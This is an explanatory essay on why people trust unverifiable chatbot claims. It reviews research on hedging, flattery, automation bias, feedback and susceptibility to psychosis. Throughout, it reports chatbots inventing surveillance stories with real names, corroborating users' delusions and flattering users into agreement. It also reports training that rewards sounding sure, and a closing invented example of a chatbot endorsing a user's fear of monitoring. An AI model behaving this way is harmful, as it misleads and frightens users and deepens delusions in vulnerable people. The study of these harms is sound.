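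Even so, a chatbot's confidence doesn't help a user judge a claim about a van outside their house. A trivia answer may well be in the training data, so a model's confidence can reflect how well it learned that answer, but the training data doesn't cover the van. If a conversation is full of talk about surveillance, a model might make the same claim about the van ten times out of ten. It would be highly confident by Liu and Cohan's measure, but this would show only that the claim fits the conversation.

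### How readers respond to confidence

People still respond strongly to these phrases. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% when it began "I am certain it's".

Rathi and colleagues used a similar task with people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the first words of the AI's reply, then chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. The researchers multiplied how often people relied on strong phrases by how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used them:

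| Language | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | Strongly worded replies people relied on | Estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

The models hedged most in Japanese, but hedging was less of a safeguard there than in English. The same bilingual people relied on hedged replies more in Japanese, presumably because hedging is ordinary politeness in that language. The last column is an estimate because the two rates come from different sets of questions and nobody in the experiment saw a complete wrong answer.

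A chatbot can seem certain without writing "I am certain" if it makes a plain statement, such as "There is a van outside your house." According to Rathi and colleagues, earlier research found that people rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones, and that models rarely describe their confidence unless someone asks.

People are also poor at judging which answers to doubt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o with the models' own confidence, calculated from the probabilities they gave to possible answers. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the right answer in 75% to 78% of cases. For people who read the models' explanations, the figure was only 59% to 60%, when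 guessing would have given 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

Steyvers and colleagues had the models explain some answers at length, explain others briefly, and give the rest with only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were most confident in the answers with long explanations, but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

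Hedging helps somewhat. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from an AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight. In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". One of the four groups had no AI. Everyone could look things up.

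| | Agreed with the AI's answer | Correct overall | Correct where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedging | 80.9% | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| AI, impersonal hedging | 77.6% | 67.9% | 40.1% |
| AI, first-person hedging | 74.8% | 72.8% | 47.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 64.7% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference to agreement and overall accuracy. Even with these hedges, people did much worse than those without AI on the questions the AI got wrong. One likely reason is that people who had an AI answer rarely looked elsewhere. About 93% of those without AI said they had based an answer on their own internet search, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers.

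The hedges appeared at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong. They improved people's accuracy because the system was right only half the time and people trusted it too much. With a more accurate system, the same hedges could have led people to reject correct answers.

The effect of hedging is hard to see in ordinary use. In a study of real chatbot conversations, Biswas and Lin found that users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers they replied to. Users tended to do both more often when an answer expressed uncertainty, but also when it appealed to research or experts, so the subject of the conversation may explain part of the pattern. Questioning meant asking the chatbot for its source or whether it was sure, which doesn't help if the chatbot has no access to the facts.

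### Why training can reward sounding sure

Human raters help shape a chatbot's later training, often by comparing two replies to the same question and choosing the better one. This favours accuracy when raters can tell which reply is accurate. When they can't, they may choose by tone or length. Suppose they pick the more confident-sounding reply 60% of the time without knowing which is right. The data wouldn't show that they chose it for its tone, so training would make the model sound more confident without making it more accurate.

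Steyvers and colleagues suggest this as one reason that models' explanations sound more convincing than the models' own confidence warrants. They cite evidence that people prefer longer and more detailed explanations, but they didn't test this suggestion. Another possible reason they suggest is that once a model has written an answer, the most probable next words are ones that support it. That would apply to personal claims too. After a chatbot has written that someone is watching the user, a confident explanation of how it knows is a natural continuation.

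Companies may also have a commercial reason to prefer confident chatbots. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges were less inclined to use the system in future (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 without hedges), even though they answered more questions correctly. One participant who saw the hedges complained that the system was too non-committal to trust.

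### Why detail makes a story less likely

A detailed story is less probable than a vague one, because more things have to be true. For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

and since P(B | A) cannot be more than 1, the two together are never more probable than A alone. Suppose the chance that somebody is watching a particular man is 1 in 10,000. If somebody is, suppose there is a 5% chance that a chatbot company is paying for it, and if so, a 10% chance that it hired a certain local firm. The chance that the whole story is true is then 1 in 2 million.

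People often judge a detailed story more probable than a simpler version of it, a mistake that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy in 1983. At a conference in 1982, they asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland that year and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although their scenario could not happen without the first group's. The invasion gives a reason for the break, which makes it easier to imagine.

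Critics of this research have argued that people sometimes misread such questions. For example, someone who sees both options side by side may take "they break off relations" to mean "without an invasion". That misreading can't easily explain this result, because each group saw only one option.

Detail can still be a good reason to believe a person. A neighbour who saw a van can describe its colour and the driver's coat, while one who is making it up has to invent those details and risks getting caught. A more detailed account is less probable in advance, but being able to give one is evidence that the neighbour saw the van. A chatbot can produce a colour for the van as easily as the word "van", whether or not there was one, so the detail is not evidence that it has any information.

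### Names that turn out to be real

An unfounded story can contain true details. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that its maker has hired a company to watch him, as Adam Hourican's chatbot told him. It claims to have seen the records, and it names two of the maker's employees and a security firm near his home. He looks them up and they all exist. He might naturally think the chatbot could hardly have guessed the names.

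But the chatbot didn't need to guess, because names of employees and local firms are in its training data or a web search away. The names would probably be real whether or not the story is true, so finding them has a likelihood ratio close to 1. With made-up but plausible numbers:

| What the man finds | Probability if the story is true | Probability if the story is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
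| The employees exist | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| The security firm exists | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| A white van drives past the next day | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.13 |
| A van arrives with a number plate the chatbot gave him in advance | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 5,000 |

If he starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 and treats the first three findings as independent, he should end with odds of about 1 to 8,200, which is almost no change. The fourth finding would give him good reason to take the story seriously, because a chatbot without access would almost never get a number plate right.

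His mistake is to compare the true story with a false one in which the chatbot put the employees' names together at random. Random names might match real people one time in a thousand, which would make the ratio 990. The realistic alternative is a false story containing real names. Better search tools make this alternative more likely, since they help a chatbot get the names right whether or not the rest is true.

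Looking up the names was still worth doing, because they could have been fake. By the numbers in the table, finding that the employees didn't exist would have cut the odds of the story to a fifth of their previous value (0.01 / 0.05). But a false story could easily pass this check, and the search couldn't test the main claim, that somebody had hired the firm to watch the man. He may not notice this, because the research felt thorough. Forer's students similarly accepted a whole description once enough of it fitted.

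People make the same mistake with ordinary sources. One participant in the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues wrote that they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title matched it. But a real link on the right subject might not support the claim next to it.

### Cautious wording for frightening claims

None of these experiments tested whether hedging helps when a claim is frightening and about the participant's own life. Kim and colleagues warn that people may act differently when they ask about their own symptoms, and the questions in their study weren't about danger.

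Hedging may help less when people are judging their own safety. Someone answering a yes-or-no medical question can switch answers when the AI sounds unsure, but someone deciding whether she is safe also has to consider how bad it would be to be wrong. Suppose a confident reply would convince the woman who heard the click that there is a 50% chance of an intruder, and a hedged reply lowers it to 10%. By the medical experiment's standards, the hedge has worked extremely well. But she will still be awake with the lights on, and if the true chance is one in several thousand, she is still badly misinformed.

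A hedge can also imply that the chatbot has some access to the facts. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people who might have seen hedges thought it had trouble answering the question, for example because it had found no information or conflicting information. That is a reasonable reading for a search engine. But when a chatbot that cannot hear the woman's home says "I'm not certain, but it sounds like someone at the window", it suggests that it has considered some evidence about the noise and found it inconclusive. "I can't hear your home, so I don't know what made the noise" would be accurate and would give her no reason to think it more likely that someone is there.

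Some people may also distrust cautious wording. A few participants thought the system hedged to avoid blame or to follow rules about medical advice. A user who already suspects the chatbot's maker could take hedging as a sign that the company is stopping the chatbot from telling him more, though the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would.

The woman lay awake even though the reply about the latch was hedged. It described the click only as "consistent with" someone testing a latch, which is true of nearly any click.

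## Why trust does not correct itself without feedback

If people learned from experience which advisers to trust, a chatbot that kept getting things wrong would lose its influence, however confident it sounded. The best-known research on algorithm aversion suggests that people do react to mistakes, sometimes too strongly.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which people chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own, would determine their bonus. The forecasts were of how well business students had done, or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts next to the right answers. The people's errors were 15% to 97% larger than the model's, depending on the task. Yet participants who had seen the model perform chose it less often than those who hadn't,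 and this was generally true even of those who had seen it beat the human forecaster.

These participants at first expected far too much of the model. In one study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only 6. People who had watched it work still expected about 15. Feedback made their expectations more accurate, but it also led many to pick the worse forecaster.

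All of this depended on seeing the right answers. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see, such as a program a doctor consults out of the patient's sight.

### A chatbot that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments with and without feedback. They registered their hypotheses before analysing the data. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. In the first two experiments, people got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

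Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the adviser was the language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and always disagreed with the participant in the fifth. The table shows how many people adopted its answer in the fifth conversation.

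| | Adviser previously always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback, unsure of own answer | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback, unsure of own answer | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: feedback, sure of own answer | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: no feedback, sure of own answer | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The adviser's record made a large difference when people learned the right answer after each conversation, but no detectable difference when they didn't. In Experiment 3, the always-wrong adviser even did better than the always-right one without feedback, by 48% to 38%, though a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Experiment 3 is the stronger test because it assigned people to feedback at random, while the first two experiments took place at different times.

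Even with feedback, 61% of people in Experiment 1 sided with an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. But they were so unsure of their own answers that about 40% would have switched by chance, so the excess was only about 20 percentage points. Some people in Naito and Shirado's box game also kept acting on an AI's supposed insight after its predictions had failed.

The result of Experiment 3 is more worrying. The last answer the adviser argued for was always wrong, and participants had been 95% sure, on average, of the right one. Even so, 67% of those whose adviser had previously been reliable gave up the right answer. A good record is a reason to listen to an adviser, but it also makes a wrong claim more harmful.

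People without feedback noticed some errors. During the first four conversations of Experiment 3, they adopted the adviser's view in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. In Experiment 2, they also rated the always-wrong adviser as more often incorrect than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But they followed it just as much in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

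### Chatbots compared with human advisers

In the fourth experiment, some people talked to GPT-5 and others to a fellow participant. Both advisers had to argue for an assigned answer, and everyone received feedback. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, before the adviser had any record, people came around to the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50% of the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in chatbots and lose it rather than build it up.

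The human advisers often knew little about the question and wrote messages about a quarter as long as the chatbot's, so the comparison doesn't show that people prefer advice because it comes from a machine. The researchers called both kinds of adviser "an advisor", but 94% of those who talked to the chatbot guessed what it was.

When participants disagreed with a chatbot, the odds that they would adopt its answer were also 1.55 times as high if it flattered them. A chatbot might flatter people because they are already starting to agree, so the researchers also looked at its opening message alone and controlled for what the participant had just written. In that analysis, the odds were 2.49 times as high. This makes it more likely that flattery helps to persuade people, but the study did not assign flattery at random.

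The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at one American university. The fourth recruited adults online but gave everyone feedback, so the evidence that people fail to adjust their trust without feedback comes only from students. They solved puzzles in a single session, with no money at stake and a model that had been instructed to mislead them. People might check more carefully when the question is whether someone is outside their house. They might also be less able to check, because the puzzles at least gave the students something to reason about.

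### Judging an adviser by agreement

People who never see the right answer can still notice whether an adviser agrees with them. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) argue that people use agreement as a substitute for feedback, and give it more weight when they feel sure of their own answer. In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots and then heard an adviser's opinion. Even without feedback, they could tell better advisers from worse ones.

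The method works if the person is usually right and the adviser's mistakes are independent of theirs. On a question with two options, suppose the person is right with probability a and the adviser with probability b. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

chance of agreeing = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

If a person is right 70% of the time, an adviser who is right 90% of the time will agree with them in 66% of cases, not much more than the 50% for an adviser who is guessing. But if the person is guessing, every independent adviser will agree with them half the time, however accurate the adviser is. The participants in Jones's experiments were close to guessing on most of the questions, and the researchers had also fixed the rate of agreement at half in the first four conversations.

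Judging an adviser by agreement fails when the adviser copies the person. Suppose a chatbot agrees with that same user 95% of the time, whether the user is right or wrong. It will be right in only 68% of cases, yet it will seem far better than the independent adviser who is right in 90%. Pescetelli and Yeung found that trust without feedback was misplaced in predictable ways when advisers shared participants' errors.

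Nine later experiments suggest that the problem is common but not universal. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) let people choose between advisers. With feedback, people overwhelmingly chose an accurate adviser over one who agreed with them. Without feedback, preferences varied widely from person to person but generally leaned toward advisers who agreed with them, although people could still tell good advice from bad to some extent.

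One way to do that is to notice an absurd answer. In earlier work by Yaniv and Kleinberger, which Jones and colleagues discuss, people guessed the dates of historical events. An adviser who dated the signing of the US constitution to 1450 would have been obviously unreliable. A chatbot's claim about a van doesn't sound absurd even if it is false, because vans do park in streets.

### When people stop checking

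Feedback also works only if people pay attention to it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots for automation bias, which they describe as using automated cues in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing". It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or to follow the machine when other evidence contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the term more broadly for any tendency to over-rely on an automated system.

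Skitka reports in *Automation* an experiment in which 80 students performed a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed buttons when something needed a response. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

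The aid failed to announce 6 out of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave 6 wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct information was on the same screen. Yet on average they underestimated the aid, believing it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%.

The aid still deserved a good deal of trust because it was usually right. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But the aid's reliability also gave people less reason to look at the gauges.

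In a second experiment, neither working in pairs nor seeing the word "Verify" next to each instruction reduced either type of error. Teaching students about the two errors reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, from 3.84 times to 2.59, but they missed as many unannounced events as before.

Professional pilots can make the same mistake. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, then wrote on a questionnaire that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

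A chatbot user can make both errors. Someone who asks for a summary of a tenancy agreement may never read the clause that the summary left out, and someone whose chatbot says a friend is avoiding them may disregard a warm message from that friend. Unlike the students, chatbot users usually have no gauge to check against that is always right.

### How soon the facts arrive

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in ordinary life is often late, hard to interpret or missing. How much of it a chatbot user gets depends on the claim:

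| What the chatbot says | When the user could find out | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| "This batter needs another egg" | Within the hour | Very little |
| "Coffee is causing your headaches" | After some weeks without it | Headaches come and go anyway |
| "You would be happier in another career" | After years | Nobody sees how the other choice would have gone |
| "Your sister resents you" | Perhaps never | She might deny it either way |
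| "Someone is secretly watching you" | Perhaps never | Competent watchers stay out of sight |

Users will judge a chatbot's reliability mostly by the claims near the top of the table, because they may never discover its errors about their sisters and careers.

Acting on a warning can remove what little feedback there would have been. Suppose the woman who heard a click at night fits a stronger lock, and nobody breaks in over the next month. She may credit the chatbot with saving her. But if there was never an intruder, nobody would have broken in anyway, so the lack of a break-in is no evidence that the warning was right.

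### An empty street

A belief in secret watchers can survive evidence against it. A man whose chatbot has told him about a surveillance van looks outside every morning for a week and sees no van. He concludes that the watchers have become more careful. If he had seen a van, he would have taken that as confirmation too.

He can't be right both times. Write W for "someone is watching me". His belief before he looks should be an average of what he would believe after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is:

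P(W) = P(van) × P(W | van) + P(no van) × P(W | no van)

If seeing a van would raise his belief, then seeing none has to lower it.

An empty street may not lower his suspicion very far, because real watchers do sometimes hide. Suppose he starts out believing there is a 50% chance that someone is watching him, with 40% for careless watchers and 10% for careful ones. The street would be empty all week only 5% of the time if the watchers were careless, but 90% of the time if they were careful or if there were none.

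| | Before | After an empty week |
|---|---|---|
| Careless watchers | 40% | 4% |
| Careful watchers | 10% | 16% |
| Nobody watching | 50% | 80% |

He is partly right, since careful watchers are now more likely than before, and if anyone is watching, they are probably careful. But he is wrong to assign the whole 50% to them. The total chance that he is being watched should have dropped to about 20%.

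More empty weeks would lower the total only a little, and never below about 17%, because the street looks empty whether there are careful watchers or none. To go lower, he would need a different kind of evidence, or to re-examine why he began at 50%. If he chose 50% because a chatbot said so, he should return to his earlier estimate, which might have been 1 in 10,000.

A chatbot may supply the excuse for the man. If he types that the street was empty, it can reply that professional surveillance teams rotate their vehicles. That is plausible as a general claim, but it would be equally true if nobody had ever watched him.

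Somebody with a real reason for fear, such as a violent former partner, faces the same difficulty, because an empty street doesn't rule out a hidden tracker. But a thorough search of the car and bags could find a tracker, and finding nothing should make the person less worried. The man's story gives him nowhere to search, and even if he found a place to search and it was empty, the watchers could have moved on the day before.

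## Who is more easily convinced

Some people would stop believing in the watchers after a week with no sign of them, and many would never have believed in them. Researchers have looked for traits that make people easier for a machine to convince, but most of the differences they have found are small. Findings on the effect of knowing about AI seem to contradict each other.

### Knowledge of AI

People who knew less about AI were keener to use it in most of the studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025). Most people expect the opposite, as did 64% to 74% of each of the four groups the researchers asked. In one study, 234 students took a 25-question test about AI, then rated how far they would let a chatbot write four assignments for them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (hand in its text unchanged). Each extra correct answer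 went with a rating 0.05 points lower, so a student with ten more correct answers would typically give a rating half a point lower.

These results imply a correlation of about −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means one measure always falls as the other rises. In three larger studies, the correlation was about −0.28 with past use of AI tools, −0.32 with preferring an AI to a human for various tasks, and only −0.07 with general openness to AI products.

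Tully and colleagues argue that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works, especially when it does something that appears to require human qualities, such as judging whether a joke is funny. In their last study, people who knew more about AI had a weaker preference for using it on these tasks, but a stronger preference for using it on tasks that seemed to need only logic or calculation.

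Naito and Shirado found that people with higher AI literacy were more likely to give up the guaranteed dollar in the box game, as though the AI had foreseen their choice. The p-value was 0.011, meaning that chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong about 1% of the time. But this was an exploratory analysis of several traits. With ten unrelated traits, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will reach that level by luck.

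The two results, if real, may be compatible, because the studies measured different kinds of literacy. Naito and Shirado's participants rated their own awareness and use of AI, while Tully's took a test with right and wrong answers. The heaviest AI users in Tully's study tended to do worse on the test, so the same person could score high on one measure and low on the other.

The studies also measured different responses to AI. Someone can let a chatbot write an essay without thinking it can predict their behaviour. Tully's better-informed participants were less eager to use AI but rated it more capable. People who think AI is capable may find it more plausible that it has predicted their choice.

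This doesn't show whether knowledge protects people from unverifiable claims. Lee and colleagues found that people who said they were familiar with AI were no more or less convinced by its invented predictions than anyone else.

### Thinking style and confidence

Lee and colleagues expected analytic thinkers to find AI predictions more credible than astrological ones. They combined a short reasoning test with a questionnaire on how much people enjoy effortful thinking ("need for cognition"). People with higher combined scores found the AI predictions slightly more convincing, by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale for each extra point, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.065).

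In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people with a higher need for cognition (a tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking) were harder for the chatbot to convince. For each standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) that a person scored above average, the chatbot was 3.9 percentage points less likely to convince them. After Jones and colleagues corrected for having tested ten such subscales, the result for changed answers narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), but the result for changes in confidence remained significant (p = 0.009).

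The results probably differ because Jones's participants had arguments about physics and logic to examine, while Lee's read a prediction that came with no reasoning. Enjoying hard thinking helps most when there is reasoning to think through, and unverifiable claims often come with very little.

How sure people were of their answer affected how easily they were persuaded much more than their preferred way of thinking did. Jones and colleagues estimate that among people who started with the right answer, the chatbot would persuade 82% of those who were 50% sure and 60% of those who were 90% sure. Among people who started with a wrong answer, the estimates were 83% and 77%, so even those who felt sure were easy to correct. Someone who is already unsure whether they are safe may likewise be easier to frighten than someone who has never wondered about it, though these experiments did not test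 that.

### Beliefs and personality

Lee and colleagues also measured paranormal belief, attitudes to AI and several other traits. Their scales had different lengths, so the table gives the results as the approximate effect of scoring one standard deviation higher on each trait.

| Trait | Change in how valid an AI prediction seemed (seven-point scale) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
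| Paranormal belief | +0.4 | Yes |
| Positive attitude to AI | +0.3 | Yes |
| Interest in investing, the subject of the predictions | +0.3 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | −0.2 | Yes |
| Age | −0.2 | Yes |
| Analytic thinking | +0.2 | No |
| Self-rated gullibility | −0.2 | No |
| Familiarity with the source of the prediction | 0.0 | No |

All of these are small compared with the gap of more than a point between flattering and unflattering predictions. The result for gullibility may also be misleading, because participants rated their own gullibility after saying how convincing they found the predictions, and people who had just accepted one may not have wanted to call themselves easy to fool.

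Paranormal belief may matter because some people see AI, like astrology, as a source of hidden knowledge about themselves. Participants who found the astrological predictions convincing tended to find the AI ones convincing too, even after Lee and colleagues accounted for the other traits.

The evidence on liking AI is less consistent. Liking AI made no detectable difference to choices in Naito and Shirado's box game, and neither did beliefs about free will. People who enjoy taking risks were more likely to leave the dollar behind and take only Box B (p = 0.003). Taking only Box B is a gamble, so the choice partly reflects a taste for risk rather than faith in the AI.

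### Expertise, age and gender

Expertise can make people harder to influence without making them more accurate, as it did for the national security professionals who discounted good advice. In Jones's experiments, students who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly, but the chatbot persuaded them about as often as it persuaded other students.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, a large study by Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2023), found no evidence that age or gender affects how far people move toward advice. Lee and colleagues did find an effect of age, with a 60-year-old expected to rate the predictions roughly 0.8 points less valid than a 20-year-old would. This was equally true of the astrological predictions, so older people may be more sceptical of predictions about their own behaviour, whatever the source,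 without being less willing to take advice on other matters. The meta-analysis also looked at the characteristics of whole samples, which can miss differences between individuals.

### Proneness to psychosis

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include hallucinations and delusions, which are false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) notes that delusional beliefs are relatively common in the general population, and that people with delusions of clinical concern hold them more firmly, spend more time on them and are more distressed by them.

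Most research on chatbots and psychosis has not measured who is at risk. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers seven articles on the subject. Six were conceptual, and one tested chatbots with simulated users.

In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25. Respondents completed a standard questionnaire about unusual experiences and how distressing they were. Of the 846 who had used generative AI, 241 scored high enough to count as at elevated risk of psychosis. A high score suggests that a clinician should look more closely, but it isn't a diagnosis.

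| | Lower risk (605 people) | Elevated risk (241 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% |
| Regards an AI as a therapist | 22.0% | 46.5% |
| Agrees: "AI helps me learn how people are spying on or monitoring me" | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| Agrees: "AI provides me facts about how others are working to harm me" | 3.1% | 17.0% |

Across all users, risk scores correlated at 0.40 with scores on a scale of delusion-like experiences involving AI. This is stronger than any correlation for AI literacy, but both questionnaires cover similar unusual thoughts, so their scores would correlate somewhat even if AI made no difference. Some people may also have agreed with the statement about spying because they had asked a chatbot how advertisers track them.

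Buck and Maheux surveyed everyone only once, so they could not tell whether psychosis-prone people seek out these conversations, the conversations make symptoms worse, or both. The two groups' answers also overlapped a good deal. Of the 52 people who agreed with the statement about spying, 20 were in the lower-risk group, and nearly 87% of the elevated-risk group did not agree with it.

Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. According to PsyPost, they found relevant notes on 126 patients and judged that 38 had suffered potentially harmful consequences, including 11 whose delusions got worse. A rate can't be calculated from these figures because they include only cases that staff happened to write down. The study also can't show how much mental illness adds to the risk, since everyone in it was a patient. Aarhus University's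 *New research* reports that Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, still thinks there is enough evidence to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

### Loneliness

Lonely people might trust a chatbot more because they have fewer people to check its claims with. Studies of loneliness have mostly examined instead whether chatbots make people feel better or worse, and have found both. Older adults in Guangzhou who used AI for company tended to be less lonely, but among these users, those who were more emotionally dependent on it tended to be lonelier (*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*). *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which AI companion use was most positively linked to well-being among the loneliest people, and other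 research that linked heavy use to lower well-being.

Loneliness is also common in accounts of harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that people sent to a support group about themselves or someone close to them. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, though only 20% of reports gave it. Social isolation appeared in 56.8% of reports, but the researchers counted it as an outcome, so in many cases it may have followed the chatbot use. Neither these reports nor the surveys show whether lonely people are more likely to believe what a chatbot tells them.

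### Grief, sleep loss and mania

The evidence on grief, sleep loss and mania comes mostly from individual cases. *You're Not Crazy* describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had been sleeping too little, using the chatbot intensively and taking a prescribed stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* adds that she was prone to magical thinking, which recalls Lee's finding about paranormal belief. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice during a manic episode brought on by drugs.

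Any of these circumstances could plausibly make someone easier to convince. But the woman had at least four of them at once, and nobody can tell from her case which ones mattered. To estimate the risk from grief, researchers would also need to know how many bereaved people talk to chatbots about the person they lost without becoming deluded.

Sleep loss is especially hard to interpret. It might make people more credulous, but it can also be an early sign of mania or the result of talking to a chatbot all night. Morrin and colleagues found sleep loss in 15.7% of the reports, probably an underestimate because the form sent to friends and relatives had no specific question about sleep.

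That form didn't ask about earlier diagnoses either. Overall, 32.4% of the reports mentioned a previous psychiatric diagnosis and 5.9% a psychotic disorder. Among people writing about themselves, the figures were 54.7% and 8.4%. Many people in both groups had no known history of mental illness, but the reports are unverified and come only from people who chose to send them.

### Small averages and severe cases

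A rare but severe effect can barely change an average. Suppose a chatbot convinces one user in 10,000 that someone is watching them, raising their belief from almost nothing to 90%, and affects no one else. Average belief would rise by 0.009 percentage points. A trial with 2,302 people, the size of the British study of personal advice, would have a 79% chance of including no such users.

Opposite effects can also cancel out. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes a randomised study lasting several weeks in which some patterns of chatbot use were associated with more loneliness and dependence, and others with short-term relief.

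Small differences between group averages can matter a great deal at the extremes. Suppose susceptibility follows a bell curve, and only people more than three standard deviations above the population average are in serious danger. They would make up 0.13% of the population, but 0.47% of a group whose average is 0.4 standard deviations higher, which is about three and a half times the share. Belonging to that group would be an important risk factor, yet more than 99% of its members would be in no serious danger.

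Risk factors may also multiply each other's effects. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that a user's vulnerabilities interact with how they use the chatbot and with the chatbot's tendency to flatter and make things up. If three independent factors each affected 5% of users and each made harm five times as likely, a user with all three would face 125 times the risk of a user with none. Only one user in 8,000 would have all three, so almost everyone in a study of any one factor would be at much lower risk.

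This makes it very hard to predict who will be badly misled. In Buck and Maheux's survey, 62% of people who agreed with the statement about spying had elevated risk scores, compared with 26% of those who didn't, so elevated scores were about 2.3 times as common among those who agreed. If the score predicted severe harm equally well, and severe harm affected one user in 10,000, an elevated score would raise a person's risk to about 2.3 in 10,000. A company that restricted everyone with an elevated score would restrict more than 4,000 people for each one it might protect, and would still miss 38% of those who came to harm.

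A person's risk can also change within weeks, after a death in the family or several nights of poor sleep. The woman who believed she was talking to her brother had no history of psychosis, so screening for one would not have identified her.

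## How a user and a chatbot build an unfounded story together

The course of a conversation also affects what a person comes to believe. The user and the chatbot can build an unfounded story together over many messages without any single reply looking very wrong.

In an invented example, a woman is claiming unpaid wages from her former employer. She asks a chatbot, "My phone battery keeps dying early. It's probably nothing, but could someone be reading my messages?" It replies, "You're right to take this seriously. Fast battery drain is a known sign of monitoring software, and your employer has a motive."

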